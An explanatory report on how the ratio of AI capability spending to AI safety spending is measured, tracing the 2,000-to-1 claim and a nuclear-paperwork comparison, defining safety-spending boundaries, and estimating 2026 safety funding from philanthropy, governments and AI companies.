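# Spending on AI capability and AI safety: how the ratio is measured and how it compares with nuclear power

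## The two claims and where they come from

Capability spending pays for the research, training and computing power that make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more. Safety spending pays for work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The spending ratio is capability spending divided by safety spending, over the same period and the same set of organisations. Since 2025 campaigners and researchers have often quoted a ratio of 2,000 to 1. Some add a comparison with nuclear engineering, where the safety documents supposedly weigh more than the reactor.

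Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. To train a model, engineers run enormous amounts of text and other data through a program and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. This takes expensive computing power, or compute, which is also used to test and run models. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so companies also spend money on security to protect their systems and weights from theft, tampering and misuse. Counting security spending as safety spending lowers the ratio of capability spending to safety spending.

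Interest in the comparison owes a lot to what the leaders of AI companies have said about the danger. The press article *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (December 2025) lists some of their estimates of the probability that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity: 25 per cent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 10 per cent from Sundar Pichai of Google, and 20 per cent from Elon Musk. Someone who believes such estimates would presumably want a lot of money to go into prevention, and budgets are one way to check whether it does.

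Another argument concerns incentives. On Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in November 2025, Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, argued that AI companies are really competing to build systems that can do every kind of mental work, including AI research, rather than chatbots (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said that whoever automates research first expects to pull away from everyone else. A week later on the same podcast, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, described the expected profits as a "quadrillion dollar magnet" that pulls companies towards speed and away from safety (Bartlett, 2025, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*). If Harris and Russell are right, money will flow to capability more or less regardless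 of what executives privately think about risk.

### The 2,000-to-1 figure

All the traceable versions of the figure come from Harris, who credits Russell. He gave it in his own words in three interviews in the spring of 2026, with Nate Hagens for the podcast *The Great Simplification* (4 March), Chris Williamson for *Modern Wisdom* (transcript in The Singju Post (2026), dated 2 April), and the writer Sam Harris for *Making Sense* (transcript in The Singju Post (2026), 10 April). The capability side is always money for making AI "more powerful", but the rest of the claim varies between interviews.

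| Interview | Money on the safety side makes AI… | Where the ratio comes from | How current it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Great Simplification* | "safe or understandable" | Russell "did an analysis" | no date |
| *Modern Wisdom* | "controllable, aligned, or safe" | "estimated by Stuart Russell" | "currently" |
| *Making Sense* | "safe" | a stat Russell "will often use" | "from 2 years ago" |

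An analysis should leave a record of its calculation, but an estimate may be a considered guess, and a statistic that someone often uses may have come from someone else. Harris gives no method in any of the three interviews and names no publication that might contain one.

The 2,000 to 1 ratio attributed to Russell can so far be traced only to Harris. No talk, paper or interview has turned up in which Russell gives the ratio himself, or a method, base year or definition of safety for it. He may have stated it somewhere, since Harris describes it as a number that Russell uses often.

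The ratio may also be out of date. If the correction Harris made on *Making Sense* is right, the ratio describes the spring of 2024 at the latest, and he was wrong to say "currently" on *Modern Wisdom*. Capability and safety spending can both change a lot in two years, and there is no reason to expect them to change at the same rate.

The shifting definition probably matters more than the date. "Understandable" brings in interpretability, which is research into what goes on inside a model. "Controllable" is wider still, because companies train their models to follow instructions, which makes the models both easier to control and something people will pay for. The ratio depends heavily on how this dual-purpose work, which makes a system both safer and more useful, is classified. Suppose capability spending is 2,000 units and safety spending is 1. Moving one per cent of the capability money,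 20 units, into the safety column reduces the ratio to 1,980 over 21, or about 94 to 1. Someone who accepted every number behind Russell's estimate but classified that one per cent differently would therefore get a ratio about a twentieth of the size.

Retellings drop what little qualification there was. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of the *Modern Wisdom* interview, gives the ratio as $2,000 on AI power for every $1 on making it safe, "according to Stuart Russell", and leaves Harris out of the attribution. A machine-made summary of the *Making Sense* interview on Summify describes the $1 as going to "AI safety research", which is narrower than any of Harris's own phrasings of the ratio. This is probably because Harris went straight on to a different figure, the money going to AI safety research organisations, and the summary combined the two.

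Harris used this other number in two of the three interviews as if it made the same point. He told Hagens that a study "last year" had found a total of about $155 million, which he rounded to $150 million, across the most significant AI safety organisations. He told Sam Harris that it was $133 million and placed the figure, from memory, in October or November 2025. He did not name the study either time. He says AI companies spend this much in a single day, though he made clear to Hagens that the daily figure is his belief.

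If the safety organisations' money covers a year, equating it with a day of company spending implies a ratio of 365 to 1, not 2,000 to 1. To get 2,000 to 1 from $150 million, the companies would have to spend $300 billion a year, or about $820 million a day. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because Harris said in April that the safety money was *less* than a day's spending, which makes 365 a floor. But they look like two different measurements. A total for safety organisations presumably leaves out the safety teams inside the companies, and nobody outside the conversation can tell whether Russell's number does too. Other published ratios differ from both.

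Harris wants the ratio to change. In response to the worry that this would hand the lead to China, he told Hagens that countries are competing over who governs and applies the technology best. The United States got to social media first and, in his view, came out weaker for it. On *Modern Wisdom* he compared the present situation to accelerating a car by a factor of 2,000 without steering it. The comparison does little to support the argument from money. Steering gear costs far less than the rest of a car, and nobody thinks cars are unsafe for that reason, because what matters is whether the steering works.

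### The weight of nuclear paperwork

The companion claim is that the safety paperwork for a nuclear power plant weighs more than the plant, or at least more than the reactor. A more precise version would state how many kilograms of paper there are per kilogram of plant. No primary source has turned up for either version. The claim circulates without an identifiable speaker, date or number, so there is no exact wording to quote. It sounds like an engineers' joke, but it could still be true.

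The claim about paperwork has a real practice behind it. Before a nuclear plant may operate, its owner has to show a regulator that it is safe enough. One way is a safety case, which is a structured, documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. There are also quality assurance records, which show that suppliers and builders designed, made, tested and installed each safety-related part as specified. A plant has a great many parts, so the pile of paperwork is plausibly large, but that doesn't establish that it weighs more than the reactor.

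Russell often compares AI with nuclear power, which would make him an obvious candidate for the author, but his comparisons on record are about risk and proof, not paper. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he starts from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of one in ten million per year. Because human extinction is far worse, he puts its acceptable chance at one in 100 million to one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

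Both ends of this range imply an actual risk of about one in a thousand per year. That is well below the 10 to 25 per cent that the executives gave, although their figures had no time period and so aren't directly comparable. In Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell gives a larger multiple, saying that we are "off by a factor of 10m". Dividing a one-in-ten risk by a risk of one in 100 million gives ten million, so this may be the same argument with a more pessimistic input.

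Harris also repeats the meltdown comparison. In the *Making Sense* transcript from The Singju Post, he says Russell put the acceptable risk for a reactor at something like one in a million per year, then adds that it is somewhere between that and one in ten million. Russell stated his number in public, yet one retelling may have introduced an error of a factor of ten. The 2,000-to-1 figure could also have changed in retelling, and there is no original to compare it with.

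Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) gives the fullest account of how Russell uses the nuclear example. It summarises a webinar he gave in January 2026 for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Russell argues that developers should prove safety before release, as builders do before a building opens and engine makers do before an aircraft flies. AI companies reply that they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk, and so should not face one. Russell answers that this "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations", or for medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. The summary gives no spending ratio or weight of documents. A regulator who demands proof will receive a lot of paper, so a point about proof may have turned into one about paperwork, but that is a guess.

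### What needs checking

People who put the two claims side by side make three statements, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that AI developers spend about 2,000 times as much on capability as on safety. The second is that nuclear engineers produce safety paperwork that weighs more than the reactor. The third is that AI development ought to be more like nuclear engineering.

For the statement about AI spending, the main things to settle are:

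- Whose money counts. Safety teams inside frontier AI companies, independent research groups and government bodies could all be in or out.
- What happens to dual-purpose work, given how far one per cent of the capability budget moves the result.
- How much of the cost of a data centre belongs to capability. A data centre lasts for years, and part of its compute serves paying customers.
- Whether both sums cover the same year and the same organisations.

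The nuclear statement compares two weights, and both depend on what is counted. "The reactor" might mean the steel vessel that holds the fuel or the entire plant, including its concrete, which is far heavier. The documents might be the safety case alone or every quality assurance record as well, and the count might include one copy of each or every copy printed. Many of the documents may never have existed on paper.

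The AI claim is about dollars and the nuclear claim is about kilograms, so even a confirmed weight would not provide a nuclear counterpart to the 2,000-to-1 figure. Paper costs little compared with the engineering, testing and inspection it records. A like-for-like comparison would require the share of a nuclear plant's cost that goes on safety.

Harris holds that AI should resemble nuclear engineering, which is a judgement about policy. Bartlett (2025), in *AI Expert*, a summary of the November 2025 interview, lists nuclear-style safety regulation among the solutions. Testing that judgement requires comparing the likelihood and severity of AI accidents with those of reactor accidents, and estimating how much risk the next dollar of safety spending would remove. It also requires asking whether the nuclear industry is a good model, since excessive safety costs can prevent plants from being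 built, and their benefits are then lost.

The two factual claims don't settle whether the conclusion is right. Even if both are true, the contrast with nuclear power would be a poor guide for AI if nuclear regulators demand far more paperwork than safety requires. If both are false and the spending ratio is closer to 50 to 1, there would still be a strong case for nuclear-grade proof of safety, provided the executives' estimates of the risk of catastrophe are anywhere near right.

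Russell's own position suggests that spending more on safety is less certain to make AI safe than Harris's use of the ratio implies. According to Stellar Moments, he argued in the webinar that nobody can quantify the risk of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) because nobody understands how they work. He suggested that training a giant black box may be the wrong way to build something that has to come with guarantees. On this view, a company could spend as much on safety as on capability and still be unable to write a safety case for its model. He argued instead for approval before release, legal liability for harm, and chips that check for proof of compliance before they run a program. A company that could produce the proof could meet all of these requirements at almost any spending ratio.

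## Deciding what counts as spending on safety

Anyone estimating spending on safety first has to choose which harms to include, whose money to count, what period to cover and what unit to use. They also have to decide whether to count only work done for the sake of safety, or to include work done for other reasons that also improves safety.

### Which harms

Many researchers use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophes, such as the collapse of civilisation or people losing control of AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects that this definition sidelines bias, toxic language, misinformation, loss of privacy, and economic and environmental damage. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also counts reliability as part of safety, including how well a system handles noisy data and inputs designed to make it fail. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have much the same concerns.

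The right choice depends on what the ratio is for. Someone who wants to know whether companies act on their leaders' talk of extinction has little use for the salaries of people who remove insults from a chatbot's output. Someone who wants to know what companies spend on not hurting their users should include them. Three boundaries cover most purposes:

- **Narrow:** research on preventing catastrophic harm or loss of control.
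- **Middle:** everything in narrow, plus evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do), safeguards against dangerous uses, monitoring of systems in use, and security.
- **Broad:** everything in middle, plus content moderation, reliability, privacy and compliance with the law.

Suppose a company spends 10,000 units on capability. It also spends 20 on research that counts as safety under the narrow boundary, 80 on the items the middle boundary adds and 300 on those the broad boundary adds. Its ratio of capability to safety spending is then 500 to 1 under the narrow boundary, 100 to 1 under the middle one and 25 to 1 under the broad one. All three ratios are correct, so readers can't tell which one they are looking at unless the boundary is stated.

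The narrow boundary covers only research. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, divide safety research into four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (making the model itself less hazardous) and systemic safety (reducing risks from the wider setting, such as malicious use). Research in any of these areas can count as narrow if it targets catastrophe. But once a company runs a monitoring method on customers' traffic every day, the running cost belongs in the middle boundary. Operating costs, unlike research costs, grow with the number of customers, so a company could double its middle total without hiring any researchers.

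### Whose money, over what period and in what unit

The simplest ratio covers only the frontier AI companies and compares spending on their internal safety teams with spending on their capability work. A wider ratio can include universities, nonprofits and governments, but it has to count both their safety and their capability spending. Comparing the budgets of independent safety groups with those of companies, while ignoring the companies' own safety teams, doesn't give the spending ratio for any set of organisations.

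In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) described government AI safety institutes as gatekeepers whose job is not to produce safe AI. An institute that only tests models would fall outside the narrow boundary but inside the middle one. Estimators also risk counting payments between organizations twice. If a company pays an outside group $1 million to test a model, that $1 million appears in both budgets.

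Both figures in the ratio also have to cover the same period. If safety spending doubled over the past year, dividing this year's capability spending by last year's safety spending gives twice the true ratio. Grants cause a similar problem because funders announce them all at once but pay them out over years. Counting a three-year grant of $30 million in the year it was announced overstates that year's safety spending by about $20 million.

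Money is the natural unit for a claim about dollars, but counting staff or compute instead can give a quite different ratio. Hendrycks and Mazeika list headcount, compute and budgets for collecting data among the resources of a safety team. An estimator who uses money has to price both sides consistently. If capability spending includes the stock that companies give their engineers as pay, safety spending should include stock pay too.

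### Purpose or effect

If everything that improves safety counts as safety spending, the category has no natural limit. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it simplistic to require all work to reduce risk directly. Accidents in complex systems also depend on an organisation's attitude to safety, the pressure to ship products, the judgement of its leaders and the cost of adding safety features. Considering these factors helps explain accidents, but it doesn't help draw up a budget, because nobody can put a figure on what a company spent on something like good judgement.

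Commercial motives make safety spending even harder to identify. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell imagined a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the cat for the hungry children. One or two such incidents would be enough to stop people buying the robots, so he saw a "huge economic incentive" to get the machines' values right. A manufacturer would therefore pay for this work even if it had no interest in safety for its own sake. Any company with customers does a lot of such dual-purpose work.

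Counting by purpose is more workable. Money counts as safety spending if the organisation would not have paid for the work had it not cared about the harms inside the boundary. If it would still have paid for a cheaper version, only the difference counts. Where the records don't allow a split, it is best to put the dual-purpose money on its own line and calculate the ratio twice, counting that line first as capability spending and then as safety spending.

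Suppose 500 of the invented company's 10,000 capability units pay for training the model to follow instructions. Counting them as safety spending instead lowers the middle ratio from 100 to 1 down to about 16 to 1 (9,500 over 600). In this example, how that one activity is classified changes the ratio more than choosing between the middle and broad boundaries does.

Classifying spending by purpose also has a weakness, because outsiders can't see the purpose and have to infer it from team names, job titles and publications. Organisations have reasons to make these look good.

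### Six hard cases

The table applies the purpose test to six items that estimators are likely to argue about.

| Item | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on human feedback | Only research on supervising models whose work people can't check | Also training to refuse dangerous requests | Also training against offensive, false or private output |
| Interpretability | Yes, if the aim is to find or prevent dangerous behaviour | Also its use in tests and monitoring | Also explaining decisions to customers and regulators |
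| Cyber-misuse classifier | Only research on methods for stopping catastrophic attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | No | Yes, on a separate line | Yes, on a separate line |
| Red-teaming before release | Only research on new tests for catastrophic risks | Yes, for serious misuse and loss of control | Also for bias, privacy and ordinary errors |
| Compute used by a safety test | Only if the test is part of narrow research | Yes, if the test counts | Yes, if the test counts |

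In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers and engineers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. People mostly prefer correct and useful answers, so a company with no worries about harm would still pay for most of this training. It would not pay for examples that teach the model to refuse a request for help with a weapon, so spending on those examples first counts as safety at the middle boundary. The broad boundary is the most likely to let in ordinary product spending here, because it includes reliability, and almost any improvement in a model's answers makes the model more reliable in some sense. An estimator who isn't strict about what counts as reliability will count most of the product as safety.

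Interpretability research is hard to classify because engineers can use an understanding of how a model works internally to look for hidden goals or to fix poor performance. A project's description is usually more helpful than the team's name. A project on detecting deception counts as safety spending under the narrow boundary, while one on making the model run faster doesn't count under any of the three boundaries.

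A cyber-misuse classifier is a program that checks requests and answers, and blocks those that would help someone break into computers. It is a safeguard, so it belongs in the middle category, together with the compute it uses on every request. It may also block honest customers, some of whom will leave. The lost sales are a cost of safety, but the total excludes them because they aren't spending.

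The purpose test works badly for spending on protecting model weights. Hendrycks and Mazeika include theft of a model among the risks of operating AI, and a thief could use a stolen model without its safeguards. But a company would guard its weights from competitors anyway, because they are among the most valuable things it owns. In principle, only protection beyond what commercial secrecy requires is safety spending, but few budgets will list it separately. The middle and broad boundaries therefore include all security spending but keep it on its own line so readers can subtract it. If the invented company spends 30 of its 100 middle units on security, subtracting them raises the ratio from 100 to about 143.

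Red-teaming means paying people to attack a model to find out how it fails. The testers also find ordinary bugs, but no company would hire a biologist to try to extract instructions for a pathogen just to find bugs. The safety purpose is clear enough for the middle definition to count red-teaming. The narrow definition counts only research that produces new methods of testing, because routine testing before each release is not research.

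The estimator should classify compute by the activity that uses it. If a safety test takes 1,000 hours on a set of chips, those hours count as safety spending, priced at the same rate as capability hours. The estimator should then subtract their cost from the capability total, since a company's overall compute bill will include both. The cost of training the tested model counts as capability spending unless researchers trained the model purely for a safety experiment, for instance a small model with a deliberate flaw that they then try to detect. That training counts as safety spending even under the narrow boundary.

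### Safety work that capability spending would deliver anyway

One way to check these judgements is to see which safety properties improve on their own as models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing* for benchmarks, the standard tests used to score models. Several of them, including Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

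They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. If *B* is the table of scaled scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then the capability score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models.

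They then ranked the same models by their scores on safety benchmarks, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and compared the two rankings with a Spearman correlation. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the more capable model is always the safer one, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

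| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answering questions used in research on supervising advanced models | GPQA | 77.7% |
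| Avoiding social bias in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and the compute used in training. The name of a research area was a poor guide to which benchmarks did. For calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, one common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, and another had 20.1 per cent. The Brier score rewards a model for being right as well as for knowing how sure to be. For robustness to attack, the correlation was 81.5 per cent on an older set of tricky language questions but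 negative on all three sets of jailbreaks.

This gives estimators a reason not to count a whole topic as safety spending just because of its name. If larger models would bring an improvement anyway, a company that pays for it as safety may be paying for capability. The high figures for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena support keeping ordinary training on human feedback out of the narrow and middle totals. The negative figures strongly support counting safeguards against misuse in full. More capable models know more about weapons, so capability spending cannot be expected to produce these safeguards as a by-product.

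Ren and colleagues also give three reasons why work gets a safety label it may not deserve. People assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is about safety. Companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. All three raise reported safety spending and so lower the ratio, so an estimate based on organisations' own labels will probably understate the imbalance.

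However, the correlations alone can't determine what counts as safety spending. They are based on benchmark scores, so a correlation of 78.7 per cent does not mean that 78.7 per cent of the money spent on preference training is capability spending. They also compare different models, whereas a safety project usually tries to improve one model. A project could make a given model much more truthful without making it any more capable, even though larger models are also more truthful. Ren and colleagues considered holding the model constant when testing a safety method, but thought that researchers tend to drop this norm once a benchmark becomes popular.

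A benchmark can also be a bad measure of a real safety problem. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was designed for experiments on whether people can get truthful answers from systems that know more than they do. A model's score on the questions mostly reflects its knowledge of science, so it is of little use in deciding whether such an experiment is worth funding. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that current tests of this kind of supervision don't separate it from capability. They go further and describe many of the methods as repackaged capability work, but the correlations alone don't establish that.

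Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of the study because it had no well-established benchmarks, so whether to count it as safety spending is a matter of judgement alone. Their sample included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which were current in 2024, and they recommended repeating the measurements as training methods change. Their question is still useful for a 2026 budget, but their percentages may no longer hold.

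### Bridges that stay up

Russell has a more basic objection to separating safety from the rest of AI. He points out that civil engineers don't treat building bridges and building bridges that don't fall down as two subjects, because staying up is part of what makes something a bridge. He thinks doing what people want should likewise be part of what makes something a good AI system, and that everyone who builds one should be responsible for it.

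According to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, a summary by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Russell wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, much as fusion researchers treat containment as part of fusion research. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported his call for rules that make companies build systems that are safe by design, instead of building them first and then failing to make them safe. In his 2024 talk, Russell called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it treats AI systems as though they had arrived in an alien spaceship and had to be made harmless. He wanted AI as a whole, and not just AI safety, to become more like aviation and nuclear power.

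If he is right, judging companies by the spending ratio could be misleading. A company that builds its systems entirely from parts it understands and can prove things about might have no safety department, and an estimator who looked for one would report an infinite ratio of capability to safety spending. Yet that company might well be safer than one that has a ratio of 1 to 1 but can't write a safety case for its model.

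This is a good reason not to treat a low ratio as the goal, but the classification is still possible. Bridge builders had to learn to make safety part of the job. According to a lecture slide in USENIX's *Learning from other fields*, one in four iron truss railway bridges in the 1800s failed, and engineers now design with a safety margin of three to six times the calculated load. Even if the firm has no safety department, an accountant can estimate the cost of the extra steel by asking what the engineers would have left out if they had designed only for the calculated load.

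The purpose test breaks down where safety can't be separated from basic function. An accountant can price a bridge's safety margin, but not the strength it needs to carry ordinary traffic, because without that there is no bridge. An AI system that never does what anyone asks is hardly a product, so the cost of getting it to follow instructions at all has no clear safety share. The test works best for things that a company adds to a system that would already sell without them. It therefore suits the industry Russell criticises, in which companies build first and try to add safety later, better than the one he would like to see.

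Russell himself has supported separate funding for safety. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and Quanta Magazine reported that by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for funds that Elon Musk contributed. In the 2024 talk he asked for a research institute with funding on a global scale, and for companies that would produce provably safe AI on a scale comparable to the "unsafe AI companies".

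Such companies would be hard to classify because their research would aim to prevent loss of control, which puts it inside the narrow boundary, but they would also be building powerful AI to sell. An estimator would have to list nearly their whole budget as dual-purpose.

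## Adding up the money spent on safety

Philanthropic donors, governments and AI companies pay for nearly all AI safety work. Donors publish the most about their spending, so their share is the easiest to estimate. The companies probably spend more than everyone else combined but publish almost nothing about it, so any total for the whole field is largely a guess about what a handful of firms spend. The estimates here are for the calendar year 2026, in US dollars. They use the narrow boundary (research on preventing catastrophe) and the middle one (which adds evaluations, safeguards, monitoring and security).

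### Philanthropy

The largest published figures are in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) by Coefficient Giving, a US grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The grant-maker committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The total here excludes its biosecurity grants, which come to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

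A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These grants add $138 million to this year's commitments but only about $58 million to what the two groups can spend in a year. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that can hardly spend that much in its first months. In August, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, and the recipients will probably spend most of it in 2027 or later.

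How much of the money counts as 2026 spending depends on how long the grants run and when they start. Taking this year's commitments as exactly $1 billion gives three estimates:

- **High:** grants last two years, with half spent in the year of the award and half in the next. That gives 1,000/2 + 351/2, or about $680 million.
- **Central:** grants last two years but start in the middle of the year on average, so recipients spend a quarter in the first calendar year, half in the second and a quarter in the third. That gives 1,000/4 + 351/2 + 168/4, or about $470 million.
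- **Low:** grants last three years and start mid-year. That gives 1,000/6 + 351/3 + 168/3, or about $340 million, plus a little left over from 2023.

Quoting the $1 billion as a year's spending therefore probably overstates annual spending by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The central method gives roughly $170 million for 2025, again leaving out 2023. This is close to the $133 million to $155 million that Tristan Harris quoted for AI safety organisations, although the two figures may cover different groups.

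A smaller grant shows how two errors can combine. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces the record of a September 2025 grant of $28,675,000 over three years to FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. That is about $9.6 million a year. If an estimator counts the full grant in 2025 and then adds $9.6 million for FAR.AI's yearly budget, the total is about $38.3 million, four times the correct figure for that year. The totals here count money only at its source, so they exclude recipients' budgets.

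Giving by other donors is harder to add up. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Longview also works on causes other than AI, so the low estimate counts half of this. The central estimate for these donors is $120 million, to allow for those that publish no total. For Coefficient Giving, the bulletin relies on public grant listings, which leave out an unknown amount of non-public grants, so a total from grant databases alone would be too low.

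The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could eventually outspend all of them. In October 2025 it announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and what it called "AI resilience", but gave no timetable and did not say how it would divide the money between the two. The high estimate includes $250 million from the Foundation, which is what it would add if it spent one per cent of the commitment on safety in a year. Counting the whole $25 billion in one year would make the Foundation's contribution many times larger than the rest of the safety total.

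Under the middle boundary, philanthropy totals $590 million in the central estimate, $370 million in the low and $1,050 million in the high. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates Western AI safety philanthropy at $250 million to $600 million a year, so the central estimate is near the top of ChinaTalk's range. That seems about right for a year in which the largest donor nearly tripled its commitments.

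The narrow total is smaller because it leaves out fieldbuilding, security and groups such as Epoch that mainly measure progress. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish how much of its funding goes to narrow research, so the totals here assume that 50, 60 or 75 per cent of philanthropic money pays for it. Some of the growth in spending also comes from higher prices. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent, so tripling spending will buy less than three times as much research.

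Donations may rise much further. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible wave of new donors, and ChinaTalk expects Western giving to go well beyond $1 billion next year, once AI companies have sold shares to the public. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Anthropic's founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Anthropic has also issued nearly 847 million shares to a public benefit subsidiary. At the $74 share price Mint assumes, these are worth about $63 billion on paper. None of this money has been spent yet, and public benefit covers much more than AI safety.

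### Governments

Government budgets are small by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and funds research on them, says it receives about £66 million a year (roughly $88 million). Congress set aside up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 for the body that is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Canada announced C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, for its own institute. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million over several years for technical help with AI safety. It also pays the staff who enforce its AI law.

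Some of these figures may be out of date. A government total on its own would need the newer budgets, but they would hardly change the overall total. Under the middle boundary, the estimates here allow $100 million, $150 million or $300 million for governments outside China, which leaves room for spending by Japan, South Korea, Singapore and others. Most of this pays for testing and standards. Under the narrow boundary, the estimates allow $20 million, $50 million or $100 million, mainly for research that the UK institute does or funds.

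| Source of money | Published amount | Year | Who reports it | Boundary | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Middle, part narrow | Grants committed, many multi-year |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Middle, part narrow | Grants, partly a forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | 2025 | *ai safety funder bulletin* | Middle, partly other causes | Money directed to grantees |
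| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | No timetable | The foundation | Mostly unclear | Pledge |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Yearly | The institute | Middle, part narrow | Budget |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | 2024 | Congress | Middle | Budget |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million | Five years | Canadian government | Middle, part narrow | Pledge |
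| European Commission | About €9 million | Several years from 2025 | The Commission | Middle | Contracts offered |

### The companies

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus US companies must publish before they sell shares to the public. The filing is the best chance so far to find a frontier AI company's safety budget in audited accounts. On the cover, Anthropic says its legal form is consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility.

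Anthropic's main cost lines don't list safety separately. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), they are running Claude (its AI model) for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety researchers' salaries and experiments presumably fall under research and development, while a classifier that checks customers' requests would add to the cost of running Claude. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its shared compute between training, research and serving customers.

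Press coverage of the prospectus doesn't mention a safety budget either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary based on a close reading, lists ten main takeaways, and none concerns a safety budget. A figure could still be somewhere in the nearly 440 pages, and only a search of the filing itself could confirm that there isn't one. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic used the document to play down how much it is willing to pay for safety, because it wants to look like a normal company to investors. If so, the lack of a figure is weak evidence that the budget is small.

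Several other sums might pass for safety spending:

- Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) mentions $200 million for work with governments on how AI changes economies and society. This is a commitment with no yearly figure, and economic disruption is outside both the narrow and the middle boundary.
- HackerNoon's *Anthropic* reports a $20 million contribution to Public First Action, a group that supports politicians who want federal limits on AI. The donation might reduce risk more than $20 million of research would, but it pays for campaigning. An estimator who counted it would also have to decide what to do with the more than $125 million raised by Leading the Future, a group on the other side.
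- In The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the newspaper reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Any sales lost through the delay stay out of the total.

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, so its accounts aren't public. Google and Meta publish their costs but don't list AI safety separately. They are far larger businesses than OpenAI, so safety would be a tiny part of the total if they did.

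Without a published budget, the best option is to estimate one from staff and compute. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and $6.6 million per employee over the past 12 months. Adding a guess of about $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025 brings the 12-month total to about $35 billion, which implies about 5,300 employees.

Salaries give a minimum cost per person. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, says that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the $80,000 to $124,000 that US professors in related subjects typically earn. The low estimate is therefore $350,000 per person, excluding stock and overheads.

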